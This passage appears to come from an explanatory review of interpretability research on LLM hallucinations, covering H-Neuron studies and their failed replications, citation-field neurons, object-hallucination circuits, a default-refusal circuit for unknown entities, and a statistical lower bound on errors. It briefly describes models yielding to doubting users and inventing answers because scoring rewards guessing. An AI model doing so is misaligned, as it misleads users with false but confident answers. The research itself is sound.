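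Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for even when the result is false or unsafe. If they are right, a model invents an answer for much the same reason that it gives in to a user who doubts it, though no error taxonomy groups these behaviours together.

Some of the four tests fit that description better than others. A model that follows a misleading document when told to answer from it does what RAGTruth's definitions require, and the benchmark scores the behaviour as correct. The main results also don't include curves for random neurons scaled by the same factors, so we can't tell how much of the change would result from any disturbance of this size.

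### Three follow-up studies

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (April 2026), Vaddi and Vaddi selected neurons separately in six domains, including law, finance and computer code. The probes transferred poorly between domains, consistent with the failures across tasks described earlier. Vaddi and Vaddi also tested the neurons more directly by changing their values in three models, using 200 new questions per domain. Setting the neurons to zero changed the error rate within a domain by 0.0019 (p = 0.316), a net change of about seven answers in 3,600 if all three models answered every question. Tripling the neurons' values had no detectable effect either.

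*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, July 2026) reported a similar result for medical questions. A few hundred random neurons from the right layer detected errors about as well as the selected ones, so the signal is spread widely. Steering the selected neurons moved the models' output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. Targeted steering did not significantly beat the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. A few of those tests included fewer than 50 errors, but the larger tests gave the same result.

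The third study seems at first to support the original claim. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (September 2026) used TriviaQA to find nine H-Neurons in Gemma 3 4B. Suppressing all nine changed the model's accuracy significantly (p < 0.001), which they take as confirmation that the set has a causal effect.

However, suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy from 0.496 to 0.472, whereas suppressing neurons that cause false answers should raise it. The evidence that H-Neurons differ from random neurons in the same layers is also weaker than the p-value suggests, because the p-value compares suppression with no intervention. Suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy to 0.482, a drop of 1.4 points compared with 2.4 for the H-Neurons. In a medical version of the model, suppressing seven H-Neurons lowered the score by 0.9 points, while suppressing the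 random set raised it by 1.8 points. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether suppression damages the model's general abilities.

They also selected neurons independently on TriviaQA, on biomedical questions (BioASQ) and on web searches (Natural Questions). No neuron appeared in all three sets. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four, TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared one, and BioASQ and Natural Questions shared none.

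The selection method produces some of this mismatch, as with the sparse probes discussed earlier, so the three sets need not reflect three separate mechanisms. If two neurons always rise and fall together, the penalty is the same whichever one carries the weight, so small chance differences in the data determine which one gets the weight. Of the 22 neurons in the three sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron outside their set. When Cavus and colleagues resampled a single dataset and selected again, the average overlap between two selections (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either) was 0.45 to 0.69. The TriviaQA probe also detected BioASQ errors with an AUROC of 0.868. Comparing lists of selected neurons is therefore a poor way to tell whether two kinds of error have the same cause.

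### What each study counted

The four studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they measured different outcomes.

| Study | Outcome | Could the model decline? | Result of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Going along with a premise, document, user or instruction | Usually, and declining was often the right response | Compliance generally rose with the neurons' values |
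| Vaddi and Vaddi | Wrong answers in six domains | Seldom, since most tasks had fixed options | No detectable change |
| Vankadaru and colleagues | Correct answers to medical questions | Seldom | No more than random neurons |
| Cavus and colleagues | Correct answers, with refusals marked wrong | Yes | Small loss of accuracy under suppression |

Suppose the neurons affect whether a model answers, but not which answer it gives. In an invented example, a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong. After suppression, it declines 13 questions, 10 that it would have got wrong and 3 that it would have got right. False answers fall from 50 to 40, so suppression works by that count. Correct answers fall from 50 to 47, so it does harm by the scoring rule of Cavus and colleagues. On a multiple-choice test, where the model has to pick an option, suppression changes nothing.

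This would explain the whole pattern, including the drop in accuracy, but nobody has tested it. The studies also differed in their models, the number of neurons and how they set the penalty. The null results could have occurred because a few neurons have little influence in a network with many near-duplicates. A direct test would scale one fixed set of neurons, let the model decline to answer, and report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, with random neurons for comparison.

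### Separate neurons for separate errors

None of these experiments compares defined types of error. References to academic papers allow such a comparison, because the title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a permanent identifier) can each be wrong. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) selected a group of neurons for each of these fields in Qwen2.5-32B, then zeroed each group or multiplied it by four while the model wrote new references. The table, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the field the neurons were selected for and the average change for the other four.

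| Neurons selected for | Number | Zeroed: own field | Zeroed: other fields | Times four: own field | Times four: other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | +6.5 | +2.5 | −71.6 | −35.2 |
| Authors | 78 | +6.2 | −1.0 | −9.0 | −12.9 |
| Year | 129 | −2.0 | +3.9 | −20.8 | −5.4 |
| Venue | 51 | −6.1 | −2.6 | −9.6 | −11.6 |
| DOI | 30 | +0.6 | −1.1 | −16.5 | +7.7 |

If each set caused the errors in its own field, zeroing it should help that field most. This was clear only for titles and authors. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so a six-point gain means about six references and could easily be chance.

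Amplification had larger effects, but many are hard to interpret. A model that invents a title usually gets the other fields wrong, because there is no real paper for them to match. The collapse after amplifying the title neurons therefore doesn't show that the fields share neurons.

The last row is more useful because amplifying the DOI neurons made DOIs worse and all four other fields better, which general damage to the model would not do. This crossover is also hard to explain with a single scale of difficulty, but it comes from one small experiment that needs repeating with more references. Chen and colleagues infer from the full set of results that the fields share some neurons but not all.

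In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a better design for comparing error types. They studied five vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and identified two groups of components in each. One group supports answers based on the image, and the other is more influential when the model reports an object that isn't there. Weakening the second group reduced such reports by 40 to 76 percent. They then applied the same intervention, without adjusting it, to other types of error. Errors about relations between objects fell by 36 to 47 percent in three of the five models. Errors about attributes such as colour fell in only two, by 17 and 23 percent.

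This suggests that object and relation errors share more of their cause with each other than with attribute errors. But the object test consists of yes-or-no questions, and in some models accuracy fell slightly even as false "yes" answers became rarer, so wrong "no" answers must have increased. Part of the effect may therefore be a general shift towards "no", which would reduce any type of error that consists of saying "yes" too often.

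### A default refusal that known names switch off

Research on circuits, which are groups of internal features that act on one another, offers stronger support for the idea that a model has some internal control over whether to answer. A feature is a direction in the hidden states that researchers can associate with a concept. They find these directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very long list.

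In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four subjects. One of the "unknown" features responds to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and to "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song.

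These features affect behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" direction to the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions and even refused to answer about a famous player. Removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced them only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. They used random directions as a control. Adding the "unknown" direction also reduced attention to the entity's name in the components that normally retrieve facts about the entity.

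Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced more of the circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They describe it as active by default until something else switches it off.

1. The format of a conversation with a user activates "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology.
2. A name the model has little information about, such as Michael Batkin, leaves them active, and the model says that it can't tell which sport he plays.
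3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model says "basketball".

When the researchers activated the "known" features for Michael Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

The circuit can misfire on a name that is generally familiar. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though less than for Michael Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The error resembles the associated hallucinations discussed earlier, in which a model draws on real associations with a name but still gets the fact wrong.

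This explains why the model answered, but not why it chose that paper. The features seem to track whether the model recognises a person better than whether it knows a particular fact about them. Ferrando and colleagues used a separate feature, linked to text about undisclosed or uncertain information, to distinguish right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.732.

The account covers cases where a model that has learned to decline is asked about a named person or thing and lacks the particular fact. It doesn't explain why a model miscounts the letters in a word, makes a slip in a long calculation, or contradicts a document it has just read. If a model has stored the wrong year for the Ebola vaccine, the circuit may work exactly as described and still not prevent the false answer.

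Even within that range, Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. When they analysed one natural hallucination of this kind in detail, they had to change the features by much more than their normal values to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan. Nobody seems to have checked whether H-Neurons feed into this circuit, although both lines of work concern a model that answers when it should decline.

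### A lower bound on errors

The theory that Kalai and colleagues published in September 2025 starts from training instead of internal parts. It begins with an easier task than writing, which is to decide whether a given text is valid. Let *V* be the set of valid texts and *E* the set of plausible errors, and suppose that the training data contain only valid texts. A test for validity consists half of texts from the training distribution and half of errors picked at random. To turn a language model into a classifier for this test, accept every text to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If that classifier is wrong on a share *err*_valid of the test, the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

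*err* ≥ 2 × *err*_valid − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted texts and their total probability in the training distribution.

To prove this, suppose the classifier accepts a share *q* of the errors and rejects a share *r* of the valid texts, so that *err*_valid = (*q* + *r*)/2.

- Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|, and there are *q*|*E*| of them, so the model generates accepted errors at a rate of at least *q*.
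- Rejected texts make up a share *r* of the training distribution, so the model gives them a total probability of at least *r* − *δ*. The valid ones can take up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this, since each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest goes to errors.

Adding the two parts gives the inequality. For example, suppose each question has one right date and 364 wrong ones, the classifier is wrong on 10 percent of the test, and *δ* is 0.01. The model must then generate errors at a rate of at least 0.20 − 0.003 − 0.01 = 0.187, or 18.7 percent of the time.

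Training on next-token prediction tends to keep *δ* small, because a miscalibrated model could predict its training text better by rescaling its probabilities. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but its *δ* would be large. Developers train assistants further in ways that may not keep *δ* small, so the bound doesn't make errors unavoidable in a finished assistant.

For those later stages, the theory's explanation is scoring. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, and declining scores 0, so guessing is never worse than declining. If a wrong answer instead loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the expected score of a guess is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a model that is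 60 percent sure should decline, because a guess has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

Gao and colleagues argue that their findings support this theory, because probes trained on finished assistants also detected errors in the assistants' base models. That is good evidence that the signal predates assistant training. But the inequality does not involve neurons, and it would still hold if the signal were spread over the whole network or absent.

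### One cause in training, several inside the model

Kalai and colleagues point out that their analysis does not depend on next-word prediction or on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. This makes the result general, but it also means the inequality can't identify the internal process behind any particular error. The two errors from the start of this reference show how grouping errors by training cause can give different results from grouping them by internal process.

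| Level | Wrong birthday | Wrong number of Ds in DEEPSEEK |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring that rewards guesses | Applies | Applies |
| Lower bound from training | Applies | Applies |
| Why validity is hard to judge | No pattern links a person to a date | The model represents spelling poorly |
| Default refusal that fails | Possible, if the name is familiar | No evidence, as the studies covered only named entities |

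The errors have the same cause in the first two rows but not in the third. The claims that all hallucinations have one cause and that they have several can therefore both be right if they refer to different levels.

A theory of training can also predict differences between types of error. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), an earlier version of the theory, implies that a calibrated model will invent facts of the kind that often appear only once in its training text. It gives no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, or in references to publications, which tend to appear many times. Yet none of the nine models that Chen and colleagues tested named a reference's authors correctly more than about 20 percent of the time. Some of those papers may have been obscure, but errors about well-known ones must have another cause, such as the model's capacity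 or the way it retrieves names.

Remedies aimed at different levels should also have different effects. Training a model with a penalty for wrong answers should make it decline more questions about both birthdays and letter counts when it is unsure. Training the same model on words spelled out letter by letter should correct its letter counts without changing its answers about birthdays.
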